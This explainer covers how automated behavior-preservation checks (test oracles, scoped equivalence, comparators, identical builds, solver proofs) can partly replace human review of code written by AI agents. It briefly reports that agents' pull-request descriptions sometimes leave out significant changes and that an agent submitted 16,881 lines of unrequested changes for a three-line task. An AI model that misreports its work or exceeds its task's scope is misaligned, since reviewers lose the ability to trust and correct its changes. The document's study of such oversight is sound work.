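# Automated behavior-preservation checks as a partial substitute for human review of AI-written code

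## Test oracles, code review and changes written by AI agents

A coding agent is an AI system that edits a codebase, runs commands and submits changes with little step-by-step direction. A change is one proposed edit to a codebase, which developers on the code-hosting site GitHub call a pull request. Software teams have mostly read changes before deciding whether to accept them. In code review, a colleague of the author reads the change, comments on it, and must approve it before it joins the shared code. Agents now produce changes faster than people can read them, which puts this process under strain.

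For some changes, a machine could do part of the code review. Refactoring restructures code with the intent of keeping its behavior the same, and porting moves a program to another language or platform with the same intent. In both cases the old program already shows what the new one should do, so a machine can compare the two. It checks for behavior preservation, which means that the new code does what the old code did for stated inputs and observables. An observable is anything the check records and compares, such as return values, output files, errors or running time.

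A program might charge 7.5% tax on invoices by calculating the tax on each line, rounding it to the nearest cent, and adding up the results. A developer asks an agent to tidy this function, and the agent submits a "refactoring" that adds up the lines first, then calculates the tax on the total and rounds once. The project's only test is an invoice with one line of $10.00. Both versions give $0.75, so the test passes. On an invoice with three lines of $1.10, however, the tax on each line is 8.25 cents, which the old code rounds to 8, for a total of $0.24. The new code takes 7.5% of $3.30, gets 24.75 cents, and charges $0.25. The change is not a refactoring, because it alters the tax charged. The gap can grow with the invoice. On 300 such lines, the old code charges $24.00 and the new code $24.75.

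### How much agents write, and who reads it

The most reliable figures on the strain come from company records. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from Jellyfish, which sells analytics on engineering teams. They compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times, assuming that the firms would have followed similar paths without the tools. In the August version of the paper, which covers 718 firms, the arrival of coding agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. There was no statistically significant rise in finished work, measured by the tasks and projects that teams marked as resolved.

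A November update covers 655 firms and runs through August 2026. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that the growth in code is larger in this update, with 44% more lines and 35.7% more pull requests. Resolved tasks rose by 13.7%, a result the economists call borderline. The time from submitting a pull request to getting it approved rose by 56.1%. The economists estimate that firms cut coding labor by 22.7% and raised review labor by 43.4%.

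On some projects, agents write nearly all of the code. AAIF's *code is cheap proof is the bottleneck* describes Grace, a platform that A Place for Mom built with agents from the first commit. In ten months, its team produced 3,478 pull requests, more than eleven a day, and merged 2,822 of them with the help of a ten-stage pipeline of review agents.

Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a poll of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the poll, which is a reason to discount the figure a little, though it is consistent with the Jellyfish records. More relevant here, 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. An agent that misread the task when writing the code may well misread it again when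 reviewing it.

AI review doesn't seem to have reduced the burden on human reviewers either. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company. Of those who answered, 56% said that keeping up with review had become harder since AI-assisted authoring began, and 22% said it had become easier. About 82% had used AI for review themselves, and they found the volume no easier to handle and, if anything, slightly harder. The most likely explanation is that overloaded reviewers turn to AI, rather than that AI overloads them, but the survey can't establish which is true.

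The evidence on whether people still review code carefully is mixed. At the Jellyfish firms, reviewers left 38.6% more comments per change after agents were introduced, and Woodruff withdrew a claim made days earlier that most teams under this load would resort to rubber-stamping. At the company that Newman and colleagues studied, 47% said they now fall short of the thoroughness they want more often, and 19% said less often.

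Agent-written code gets even less human review in public repositories. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub and found that 61% got no review and only about 16% were reviewed by a human. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and humans, 29% of the agents' and 35% of the humans' got no review, and humans reviewed about 30% of each. So agents did not cause the neglect; many open-source projects never reviewed much. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on pull requests by people.

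The pressure to shorten review is likely to grow. In the economists' simulation, as Woodruff relays it, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review keeps its present pace, and rises 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding does. A team can speed up review by making each change easier to verify or by approving more changes without looking at them, and approval times alone would not show which it had done.

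### What a human reader contributes

Finding changed behavior is only one reason to review code. Newman and colleagues also list improving the code, passing on knowledge, keeping the team informed, and sharing ownership. In their survey, 71% of developers said their reviewing had moved toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed.

Intent is the clearest example of what behavior comparisons miss. One interviewee said that when they asked authors whether they had meant to include a piece of agent-written code, the answer was often no. Comparing old and new behavior would not reveal this, because superfluous code can leave every output unchanged. A reviewer of the invoice program might ask why someone changed the rounding code, whether the tax authority prescribes a rule, or whether the company still needs the function.

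A comparison can also miss security problems. If the agent's new version also wrote each customer's card number to a log file, a check that records only tax amounts could still pass. In their guidelines, OWASP, a software-security organization, and Debian, a project that maintains a free operating system, require human review of every pull request for reasons of security and human responsibility. Some companies take the opposite approach, such as StrongDM, which instructs its agents that humans must not review the code.

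One person interviewed by Newman and colleagues hesitated to automate review because they considered it the main way of understanding what was happening in the product. This understanding may also affect a team's capacity to review. Woodruff reports that in the Jellyfish data, the reviewer already knew the code in 82.8% of reviews. If people learn a codebase partly by reviewing it, a team that stops reviewing will have fewer people able to review when it needs them. This is an inference, and nobody seems to have measured how fast such knowledge decays.

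The 2026 studies don't establish how many defects reviewers find, because none of them planted known faults and counted how many the reviewers caught. Newman and colleagues collected perceptions instead, and 40% said subtly incorrect code had become more common since AI-assisted authoring, while 26% said it had become less common. One interviewee recalled an AI-written fix that solved its problem but broke how people view mail, which the team noticed only after the change had gone in. Woodruff points out that bug reports per developer did not rise significantly at the Jellyfish firms, though more code was arriving and in a worse state, and concludes that reviewers must be catching the difference. That may be so, but bug reports are very different from outages, as Woodruff concedes, and firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most. Without a human detection rate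 from these studies, any claim that an automated check finds more or fewer faults than human review would be a guess.

### The test oracle problem

Judging a change by running it requires inputs and a way to tell whether the outputs are right. Computers are good at producing inputs, but judging the outputs is harder, and software researchers call this the test oracle problem. A test oracle is whatever determines whether a program's output for a given input is right. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of 694 publications, Barr, Harman and colleagues define it as a partial function that takes a record of what a tester did to a program and what the tester observed, and returns true or false. "Partial" means that it may return no result for some records. The only test in the invoice project is an oracle of this kind, since it checks the output for one invoice and no others.

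In 1982 Elaine Weyuker described programs for which no practical oracle exists. People write such programs to find answers they do not already have, as when they simulate a wing that nobody has built. Davis and Weyuker proposed using a pseudo-oracle, a second program written independently for the same task, perhaps in another language, and run on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong, while matching outputs raise confidence in both, provided that the two programmers did not make the same mistake.

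Barr and colleagues classify oracles by the source of their verdicts. A specified oracle is based on a formal statement of what the program should do. For the invoice program, this would be the tax rule, including rounding, written precisely enough for a machine to apply. Few projects have such specifications, and those that exist quickly go out of date.

A derived oracle comes from another artifact, such as documentation, records of earlier runs, or another version of the program, and pseudo-oracles are one kind. An implicit oracle needs no knowledge of the particular program because it checks for events that are wrong in almost any program, such as a crash or a memory leak. It takes little effort to use, but it would pass both versions of the invoice code, since neither crashes. When none of these oracles is available, a person, called the human oracle, has to judge the output using informal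 expectations and knowledge of the field. Much of the research on human oracles aims to give that person fewer and more readable cases to judge.

Code review overlaps with the human oracle, but a reviewer usually reads the code and predicts what it will do, whereas a human oracle examines what it did when it ran.

### The old version as an oracle

Regression testing checks whether a new version of a program has disrupted what the old one did. Barr and colleagues observe that it implicitly assumes the previous version can serve as an oracle for existing functionality. The old program is therefore a derived oracle, and an unusually convenient one, because it gives an answer for any input it can process and nobody has to write down the expected answers. It also predates the change, so any misunderstanding the agent has of the task cannot have shaped it. Tests that the agent writes along with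 its new code lack this protection. If the agent in the invoice example had written a test for three lines of $1.10, it could easily have given $0.25 as the expected answer.

The old version resembles a pseudo-oracle but is not independent of the code being tested. A refactoring starts from the old code and usually keeps its mistakes, so agreement between the two versions is weak evidence that either is correct. This does not matter for behavior preservation, which only requires that the two behave the same. But if the law requires rounding on the total, the old invoice code was always wrong, and a version that corrected it would fail the comparison.

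All of this applies only when behavior is supposed to stay the same. Barr and colleagues define the limits precisely. Let D₁ be the oracle that judges the current version, D₂ the oracle that should judge the next version, and ΔD any verdicts the change adds.

- When a change corrects a fault, the desired behavior has not moved, so D₂ = D₁.
- When a change adds a feature, the old verdicts stand and new ones join them: D₂ = D₁ ∪ ΔD.
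- When the requirements themselves change, there is at least one case on which D₁ and D₂ disagree. ΔD then overrides D₁ wherever it applies, and D₁ holds elsewhere.

D₁ represents what people want from the program, and the old program is only evidence of that. When a change corrects a fault, the old program gives the wrong answer on the inputs that trigger the fault, so a good fix must behave differently on them. A comparison with the old version can still check all the other inputs, but someone must specify which those are. When a change adds a feature, the comparison can check existing uses but not the new ones. It can check the whole program only for refactorings and ports, and even then a person must first decide that nothing was meant to change. The agent's label helps in one respect, because calling a change a refactoring is a claim that a machine can try to refute.

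### What a comparison can establish

Let P be the old program, Q the new one, and X the set of inputs that matter. The two are equivalent on X if P(x) = Q(x) for every x in X. A single input on which they differ, such as the invoice with three lines of $1.10, refutes equivalence. (This assumes that each program always gives the same output for the same input, though real programs sometimes don't.) Agreement is weaker evidence, because a thousand matching inputs prove equivalence on X only if X contains no others.

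Testing every input is rarely feasible. If an invoice has exactly three lines, each priced from one cent to $100.00, there are 10,000 possible prices per line and a trillion possible invoices. A machine making a million comparisons a second would take about twelve days to check them all, and more than three hundred years if there were a fourth line. An equivalence proof instead covers every input by reasoning about the code. This works for some programs, but by Rice's theorem no general method can decide equivalence for all of them.

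The choice of test inputs matters more than their number. If an invoice has only one line, rounding each line and rounding the total give the same result at every price, because the line is the total. The project already has one test with a single-line invoice, and ten thousand more like it would all pass whichever way the code rounds.

A check on a change can come out in four ways, depending on whether the change is in fact acceptable:

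| | The check passes | The check fails |
|---|---|---|
| The change is acceptable | The team accepts a good change without reading it | False alarm: someone spends time on a good change |
| The change is faulty | Missed fault: the fault reaches users | The check has caught a fault |

Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is actually correct, so it misses no faults, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct, so it raises no false alarms. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a check that fails every change is sound and one that passes every change is complete. In general, no oracle has both properties.

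A check can miss a fault because it runs too few inputs or because it doesn't record the behavior that changed. The invoice check compared the right thing, the tax charged, but on too few inputs, so adding inputs could fix it. In the case of the logged card numbers, the check could have run every invoice and still passed, because it never recorded the log. A check can also raise a false alarm by comparing something that doesn't matter. If the agent's version writes its log entries in a different order and nobody cares about the order, a check that compares logs word for word will fail a good change.

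How far a team can trust a pass also depends on how many of the submitted changes are faulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team receives 1,000 changes, 50 of them faulty, and that its check catches 80% of the faulty changes and wrongly fails 10% of the good ones. The check fails 135 changes, 40 of them faulty, so people read 135 changes instead of 1,000. It passes the other 865, of which 10, or about 1.2%, are faulty. If the agents become less careful or take on harder work, and 200 of the 1,000 changes are faulty, the same check passes 760 changes, of which 40, or about 5.3%, are faulty.

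## Deciding what a change must leave unchanged

Before comparing old and new behavior, a team has to decide how much of the old behavior should stay the same, which depends on the kind of change. InformIT's *Changing Software and Legacy Code*, an excerpt from a book by the programmer Michael Feathers, lists three things a change can alter: the structure of the code, its functionality, and its use of resources such as time and memory. Refactoring normally alters only the structure, and optimization only the use of resources. Bug fixes and new features also alter functionality, but only a small part of it, and the rest should stay the same.

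| Kind of change | What should differ | What should survive |
|---|---|---|
| Refactoring | The organization of the code | All behavior, though speed may shift a little |
| Port | The language or platform | All behavior, except details peculiar to the old platform |
| Dependency upgrade | The version of an outside library | All behavior, except where the team wants a correction made in the library |
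| Speed improvement | Running time or memory use | Everything else |
| Bug fix | Results on inputs that trigger the bug | Results on all other inputs |
| New feature | Results for the new uses | Results for existing uses |

A comparison with the old program can check only the last column. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) points out that refactoring needs a structural goal as well as preserved behavior. A change that did nothing would pass the comparison, so someone still has to judge whether the reorganized code is better. A speed improvement likewise needs a measurement showing that the program got faster.

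Dependency upgrades are good candidates for comparison because reading the change helps little. The agent may edit a single line, the version number, while thousands of lines change inside the library.

New features are less clear-cut than the table suggests. In Feathers's example, a programmer gives a music player a method for replacing track listings, which changes no behavior until other code calls it. Adding a button that calls the method adds behavior, but the screen also looks different and may take a microsecond longer to draw. A check that compared screenshots would fail the feature wherever the button appeared, so someone has to say which existing behavior the feature may change.

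### Splitting mixed changes

An agent that fixes a bug may also tidy the code around it, in which case two rows of the table apply. Suppose a change corrects the tax on refunds and also reorganizes the whole invoice program. A comparison of the first and last versions has to allow differences in refunds, because the fix should change them. The comparison could therefore easily miss any damage the reorganization did to refunds.

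Splitting the change in two keeps errors in the reorganization from being mistaken for effects of the refund fix. Let V₀ be the original program, V₁ the reorganized program with the refund bug still in it, and V₂ the corrected program. V₁ must match V₀ on every invoice, including the wrong answers on refunds, and V₂ must match V₁ on everything except refunds.

Agents mix purposes, but whether they do so more than people depends on what is counted. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that 39.9% of 213 agent-written pull requests had multiple purposes, compared with 12.2% of the human-written ones. Some of these only combined code with its tests, which is harmless. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for refactoring inside patches meant to fix bugs or add features, and found it in 21.43% of 3,691 agent-written patches and 36.72% of the human-written ones.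 That study used a benchmark of Java issues and models that have since been surpassed, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

Some cases are far more extreme than the average. In one that Tian and colleagues describe, the issue was to remove three lines of unused code, and the agent submitted 16,881 lines of changes across 89 files. Across their sample, patches with unrequested refactoring were less likely to compile, but the refactoring was not significantly associated with whether a patch resolved its issue.

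A machine can do some of the splitting. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents RucTangle, a tool in which an agent groups the edits by purpose and orders the groups. The tool applies the groups one at a time and checks after each step that the program's tests still load. When a step fails, it reorders the groups, has the agent revise them or, as a last resort, merges neighboring groups. On 131 agent-written patches, every version RucTangle produced passed this check, while 20.6% to 37.4% of the histories from four other methods contained a version that failed.

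Some edits cannot be separated. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, one edit replaces the entry "local" with "sqlite" in a list of storage systems, and another changes the default from "local" to "sqlite". With only one of these edits, the default is not in the list and the program cannot start.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether split histories help with repairs. They asked two other agents to fix 453 agent-written patches that had broken passing tests. With RucTangle's history, the first-attempt success rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3% for one agent and from 30.8% to 36.0% for the other. The repair agents were also told which step probably caused the failure, which may account for part of the gain. The experiment did not measure whether splitting makes behavior comparisons more reliable, so that claim rests on the argument about refunds above.

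### A two-part rule for bug fixes

To separate what a bug fix should change from what it should leave alone, Kiro's *The bug fix paradox*, an article from the makers of an AI coding tool, uses two definitions. The bug condition C picks out the inputs that trigger the bug. The required result P describes what the program should do on them. (The letter P stood for the old program earlier; here it is a requirement.) The rule then has two parts:

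- Where C holds, the new code must satisfy P.
- Where C does not hold, the new code must behave exactly as the old code did.

Kiro's example is a search tree, which stores numbers with smaller ones to the left of each number and larger ones to the right. When the program deletes a number that has others below it on both sides, it replaces it with the smallest number on the right. The buggy code starts searching for that replacement one step too far down. If 5 is at the top with 3 on its left and 7 on its right, deleting 5 makes the code start below 7, where it finds nothing and crashes. C therefore covers numbers that have others below them on both sides, where the number directly below on the right has nothing on its own left. P requires that the deletion finishes, that the number is gone, and that the tree is still in order.

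The table applies the rule to three possible fixes. The second tree has 5 at the top, 3 on the left, 8 on the right, and 6 to the left of 8.

| Version | Delete 5 from the first tree (C holds) | Delete 5 from the second tree (C does not hold) |
|---|---|---|
| Old code | Crashes | 6 moves to the top |
| Fix 1: catch the crash and return the tree untouched | 5 is still there, which violates P | 6 moves to the top, as before |
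| Fix 2: fill the gap with the largest number on the left | 3 moves to the top, which satisfies P | 3 moves to the top, a change |
| Fix 3: start the search one step higher | 7 moves to the top, which satisfies P | 6 moves to the top, as before |

Only fix 3 passes both parts. Fix 2 would satisfy a user who reported the crash and leaves a valid tree, but it rearranges trees that the bug didn't affect.

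The rule fails if C is drawn badly. If C covered every number with neighbors on both sides, the second tree would fall inside it, and fix 2 would pass. If C covered only the exact tree in the bug report, the rule would require the new code to keep crashing on all similar trees. Kiro drafts C and P itself, so the same misunderstanding could affect both C and the fix. As a safeguard, it shows C and P to the user before writing any code, and it first runs its tests on the unfixed program, where tests inside C should fail and tests outside C should pass. The article reports no success rates, so it supports the logic of the method but gives little evidence of how often the method works.

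*PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for security patches, uses a similar rule with a different standard of comparison. A patch must stop the original attack and variants of it. On harmless inputs, the patched program's output must match that of a version with a reference patch, which represents the intended behavior better than the vulnerable program does. A team reviewing a new bug fix has no reference patch, so it must compare the fix with the old program on inputs outside C.

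### Why an agent's label is not evidence

The strictness of the check depends on the kind of change, so it matters who classifies the change. If an agent can call its own change a new feature, the check will accept differences in behavior that it would reject in a refactoring. It is safer to classify the change from the original request, which existed before the agent wrote anything.

The usual labels for code changes are also imprecise. Many projects follow Conventional Commits, which labels changes with short tags such as "feat", "fix", "refactor" and "chore". *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026) reproduces a definition of a refactor as a change that neither fixes a bug nor adds a feature. This definition does not mention preserving behavior, so it could cover a change in which an agent deletes a function that other people's programs call.

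Descriptions sometimes don't match the code. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored 23,247 agent-written pull requests and found a serious mismatch in 1.7% of them. The rate was 3.5% for refactoring and 4.0% for chores (routine upkeep). When the researchers sorted mismatches by hand, the most common problem in refactorings was a description that left out significant changes. These rates are rough, because the automatic score caught only 55% of the misleading descriptions in a hand-labeled sample and about a quarter of its flags were wrong. The score was also based on features such as the description's length and the types of file changed, without running the code, so a description could score well and still be wrong about behavior.

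In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) looked for breaking changes, which alter a program's public interface so that code relying on it may stop working. Examples include removing a function or changing the parameters it accepts. Their data came from AIDev, a collection of pull requests by five coding agents (Li, Zhang and Hassan, *AIDev*, 2026).

Ferdous and colleagues kept only Python projects and five kinds of change, which left 4,798 pull requests by agents and 1,026 by people. They split these into single-file edits and discarded those to tests, examples and other peripheral code. A program then reconstructed the code before and after each of the remaining 60,324 edits and searched for 17 patterns that signal a broken interface. Two of the researchers checked 94 of the detections by hand, and one confirmed 90 of them and the other 88.

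Agents did better overall, with potential breaking changes in 3.45% of file edits against 7.40% for people. Measured by pull request, the rates were 11.3% and 21.18%. For refactoring and chores, however, the order reversed:

| Kind of change | Agents' file edits with a potential break | People's file edits with a potential break |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fix | 2.69% | 5.32% |
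| Speed improvement | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chore | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All five | 3.45% | 7.40% |

The rates by pull request are hard to compare, because human pull requests contained about 36 of these file edits each and agent pull requests about five. The breaks are only potential, since the study did not check whether anybody used the altered interfaces. Some may have been deliberate, as when a refactoring renames a function. The method also misses any fault that does not change the interface. For example, the invoice change that rounded the tax once instead of line by line would have counted as safe. The data end in August 2025, so newer agents may do better or worse.

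Even so, the study gives teams a reason not to relax their checks when a pull request is labeled "refactoring". *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), which introduced AIDev, explains that a language model sorted the pull requests by their titles and descriptions, so "refactoring" in the table means that the text sounded like refactoring. Agents broke interfaces more than twice as often in these changes as in bug fixes.

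### Writing down the scope

Once a team has settled what kind of change it is dealing with, it can write down exactly what it will compare. Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, call the result scoped observational equivalence. The scope has four parts:

- D, the input domain, is the set of inputs that the claim covers, including any stored data the program starts with. For the invoice program, it might be all invoices with 1 to 500 lines and prices from one cent to $10,000.
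- O lists the observables, with a comparator for each one. A comparator is the rule that decides whether two recorded behaviors count as the same.
- Γ, the environment, records assumptions about everything outside the program, such as the tax table, the clock and the versions of libraries.
- τ sets the time limit and says how to treat a run that exceeds it.

The old and new programs are equivalent within this scope if, for every input x in D,

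O(old(x)) = O(new(x)),

where both programs run under the same Γ and τ. A scope that leaves out negative prices makes no claim about refunds. Kachroo and colleagues insist on fixing the scope before the assessment, so that nobody can define a difference out of existence after finding it.

For a bug fix, the team can use the same scope but remove from D the inputs that satisfy C, and check those inputs separately against P.

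### What each comparator hides

Strict comparators raise more false alarms, and loose ones hide more faults. The four common choices differ in what they ignore:

| Comparator | When two outputs count as the same | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Exact bytes | Every character matches | Nothing in the recorded output, but it fails harmless differences such as an extra space |
| Parsed structure | The values match after a program has read both files | Spacing, the order of named fields, and often the difference between 0.1 and 0.10 |
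| Numeric tolerance | The numbers differ by less than a set amount | Any error smaller than that amount |
| Normalized output | The outputs match after a script has sorted lists or blanked out dates | Every fault in the order or the dates |

Comparing parsed contents works well for a settings file, where spacing rarely matters, but not for a file that the program signs digitally, because changing one space invalidates the signature.

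With a numeric tolerance, the invoice check would have missed the change. The old code charged $0.24 on the three-line invoice and the new code charged $0.25, so a check that allows differences of up to and including one cent accepts the change. A tolerance of 5% also accepts $24.75 in place of $24.00 on the 300-line invoice. Whether a tolerance is reasonable depends on how the number is used next. Kachroo and colleagues examined two programs that each divide 10 by 3 and add up the first 16 digits after the decimal point. One uses exact long division and gets 48. The other uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which stores a rounded value ending in 5, and gets 50. The final answers differ by 2 even though the quotients differ by far less than any usual tolerance.

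Normalization is often necessary, since a report stamped with the current time will never match an earlier one byte for byte. But a script that blanks out every date would also hide a wrong due date on an invoice. It is better to remove only the field known to vary and compare the rest strictly.

Kachroo and colleagues start from strict defaults and require the team to declare each exception. Errors from the original and changed code must have exactly the same type, although the team may choose how much of the message to compare. Events outside the program, such as file writes and log entries, must occur in the same order unless the team declares the order irrelevant in the scope. If one version times out, the other must too. The advantage is that each exception leaves a written record that a person can question.

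### Hyrum's law and the observables teams forget

Documentation is a natural source of observables, but it doesn't cover every behavior users depend on. Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, observed that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on every behavior they can observe, whatever the documentation promised. This is known as Hyrum's law.

eaftan, in *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law*, applies it to hash tables, a common way of storing data for quick lookup. A hash table lists its entries in an order that follows from its internal arithmetic, and its documentation may warn users not to rely on that order. They rely on it anyway. An agent that swaps one hash table for another can honor every documented promise and still break their programs.

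Taken literally, the law would forbid all change, since even Feathers's button slows the screen by a microsecond. But a team can use it to decide where to list more observables. If every caller of a function is in the same repository, the team can find them and see what they use. A public library has callers that its maintainers will never see, so its list of observables should be longer.

Speed and memory use are easy to overlook because both can get worse while the answers stay right. A rewritten function might sort a list again for every item in it, which nobody would notice in a test with ten items. Kiro describes a memory leak in RocketMQ, a messaging system, which added entries to a table under one key and tried to delete them under another, so no deletion succeeded and the table grew without limit. A check that recorded only whether each call finished could have passed this code every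 time. Kiro acknowledges that its method is weaker for performance and for race conditions, which are faults that depend on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first.

Text and ordering matter when another program reads them. A caller may search an error message for the words "not found" to decide what to do next, so a friendlier wording can break it. A monitoring system may raise an alarm when a particular line appears in the logs, and it will miss that line if an agent rewords it. Most of the value of a page of search results is in the order, and a comparator that sorts the old and new results before comparing them would pass a page with the best result at the bottom.

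Access rights may not appear in the output. A new version of an export function could write the same file, byte for byte, but leave it readable by every account on the server. To catch this, a check has to record the file's permissions as well as its contents, and try the function as a user who should be refused.

### Three verdicts instead of two

Kachroo and colleagues built a tool called FEAGENT around their definition. It targets programs that a team cannot run, for instance because they need an obsolete or licensed system. The tool first maps how the parts of each program call one another and pass data. A language model then proposes inputs likely to expose a difference. Two further model sessions each receive one of the programs and predict what it will do on each input, and neither sees the other program or the other prediction. Ordinary code compares the predictions and applies fixed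 rules to reach one of three verdicts:

- "Inequivalent" requires a stable difference on an input within the scope, or a clear contradiction in the code, such as incompatible interfaces.
- "Equivalent" requires evidence on every mandatory point of comparison and no known contradiction. It is not a proof.
- "Unclear" covers everything else, including conflicting predictions and code that the tool could not trace.

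A check that can only pass or fail a change has to count missing evidence as one or the other. Adding a third verdict, "inconclusive", lets a team send those cases to a person.

The researchers ran FEAGENT on 1,200 pairs of short programs from EquiBench, a benchmark that labels each pair equivalent or not. FEAGENT's results differed from 230 of the labels. Running the programs confirmed that 216 of those labels were wrong, or 18% of all the labels in the test.

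They then used an agent to fix issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects, and kept the 331 patches that passed all the tests. FEAGENT flagged 109 of them as not equivalent to the human-written reference patch. When the researchers ran both versions on inputs based on FEAGENT's reasoning, 94 patches behaved differently from the reference, or 28.4% of the 331. Of the other 15 flags, 14 were wrong and one was inconclusive.

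In one confirmed case from the web framework Django, both patches returned nothing, so comparing return values would not have distinguished them. The reference patch called for clearing a cache of stored records without naming a database, while the agent's patch cleared it only for the default database. The tool detected the difference only because it counted effects outside the function as observable behavior.

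The 28.4% measures divergence from a reference patch, not the rate of faulty patches. Two good fixes can both satisfy P and still differ on inputs where the bug condition holds. Kachroo and colleagues did not separate those differences from damage to behavior that should have been preserved. They also did not run the patches that FEAGENT left unflagged, so the true share that diverged could be higher. They recommend running both programs, or proving them equivalent, whenever possible.

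## Checks that cover every input: identical builds and equivalence proofs

The strongest checks cover every input in the stated domain, so nobody has to guess which inputs would expose a fault, but they work only for some changes. An identical build can show that edits to comments and layout preserve behavior, and an equivalence proof can do the same for some deeper rewrites, mostly of small functions.

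### Identical builds

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a computer. It discards comments and spacing, and in many languages it also discards the names of local variables. If an agent edits only these things, the old and new source can compile to the same file, byte for byte. The computer then runs the same instructions as before, whatever the input.

The comparison requires a reproducible build, meaning the same source always compiles to the same file. Many builds aren't reproducible because the compiler writes the time or a folder name into its output. A team can check for this by building the old version twice and comparing the results before building the new one.

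Some harmless edits fail this check. For example, adding a comment changes the line numbers of the code below it, which changes the compiled file if the program prints line numbers in its error messages. Wrongly passing an edit that changes behavior is rarer, because the behavior would have to depend on something outside the compiled file. The program might read its own source code as it runs, or the agent might have edited a settings file in the same change.

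The developers of Go, a programming language, use a tool called toolstash when they rework their compiler. It runs the old and new compilers on the same code and checks that they produce identical object files, the compiled pieces of a program. If the files differ, it finds the first instruction that differs. A script in *cmd/toolstash* repeats the comparison across Go's standard library for every supported operating system and type of processor. Comments in Go's *unified test* show that such comparisons need exceptions, such as for the compiler's version number.

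For each library package, identical object files mean that switching compilers cannot change what the package does. But the packages are only test inputs for the new compiler, which could still mistranslate a program outside the library. The same limit applies to the browser project Ladybird, which found that its old and new compilers produced identical bytecode on its test inputs.

Black, a tool that reformats Python code, compares syntax trees, which represent the code's structure without its layout, instead of compiled files. It allows three limited differences between the trees, one of them in the spacing of docstrings, which are descriptions written inside the code. The check can therefore miss a change in behavior, because a Python program can read its own docstrings and print them as help text. The developers also use Black's *fuzz.py* to run the comparison on randomly generated Python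 programs.

A mismatch between builds is weak evidence of a fault. In *Detecting Trivial Mutant Equivalences via Compiler Optimisations*, Kintis, Papadakis and colleagues (2017) compiled programs with and without small edits known to leave behavior unchanged. The compiled code was identical for about 30% of the edits in C and 54% in Java. A typical edit changed a single symbol, so an agent's larger refactorings would probably match less often.

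People make mistakes on this question too. Kintis and colleagues cite a 1980 study by Acree in which testers correctly judged whether such edits changed a program's behavior about 80% of the time. In 8% of cases, they said an edit preserved behavior when it did not. The study is old and the edits were tiny, but it is a rare measurement of how well people do the job these checks would take over.

### Why no tool can settle every pair

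When the compiled files differ, checking equivalence requires analyzing what the two programs compute. Rice's theorem limits any tool that does this. It states that if a question about what a program computes has different answers for different programs, no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program.

No tool can always tell whether two programs are equivalent. Suppose one could, and take any program M that may or may not finish. Let P be the invoice program, and let Q run M, discard the result, and then do exactly what P does. If M finishes, P and Q agree on every invoice, but if M runs forever, Q never produces an answer. Checking P and Q with the tool would therefore show whether M finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

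The theorem still allows a tool that answers correctly for many pairs of programs and returns "unknown" for the rest. All the methods below work this way.

### Asking a solver for a difference

A solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy every condition in a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. To compare two functions, a tool translates both into conditions and adds the condition that their outputs differ.

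Suppose an agent simplifies the function that calculates 7.5% tax on one invoice line. The price p is in whole cents, and division drops the remainder:

- Old: (75 × p + 500) / 1000
- New: (3 × p + 20) / 40

The agent has divided all three constants by 25, which looks harmless. The comparison then takes three steps.

1. Encode both functions. Both use 32-bit numbers, so a result that reaches 4,294,967,296 wraps around and starts again from zero. The encoding has to include this.
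2. Ask whether any 32-bit value of p makes the two results differ.
3. Read the answer. The solver finds such a price, for example p = 57,266,224, or $572,662.24. In the old function the sum before division is 4,294,967,300, which wraps around to 4, so the tax is zero. The new function charges $42,949.67.

The new code corrects the old code's result for this item, but that is still a change in behavior. If the team's scope only includes prices up to $10,000, it can add the condition that p is between 1 and 1,000,000 and run the solver again. The solver now returns "unsatisfiable", meaning the two functions give the same result for every price in this range.

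A computer could also have tried a million prices one by one. The solver becomes worthwhile when a function has several inputs, as with the trillion possible three-line invoices, because it can rule out whole groups of values at once.

### Bounds on loops and memory

Loops are harder to check than a fixed list of conditions, because an invoice can have any number of lines. Many tools unroll the loop, copying its body a set number of times and ignoring any further iterations. With ten copies, a pass covers invoices of up to ten lines. If the agent's version stored the line count in a single byte, which wraps to zero after 255, the check would miss the fault, which would first appear on an invoice with 256 lines.

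*C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) describes a real case of this kind. A C program stores the length of a text in a 32-bit number. For a text of 2³² + 3 characters, the stored length is 3, so the program copies only three characters. An AI translation into Rust gets the same wrong length but then goes through the whole text, runs out of room and crashes.

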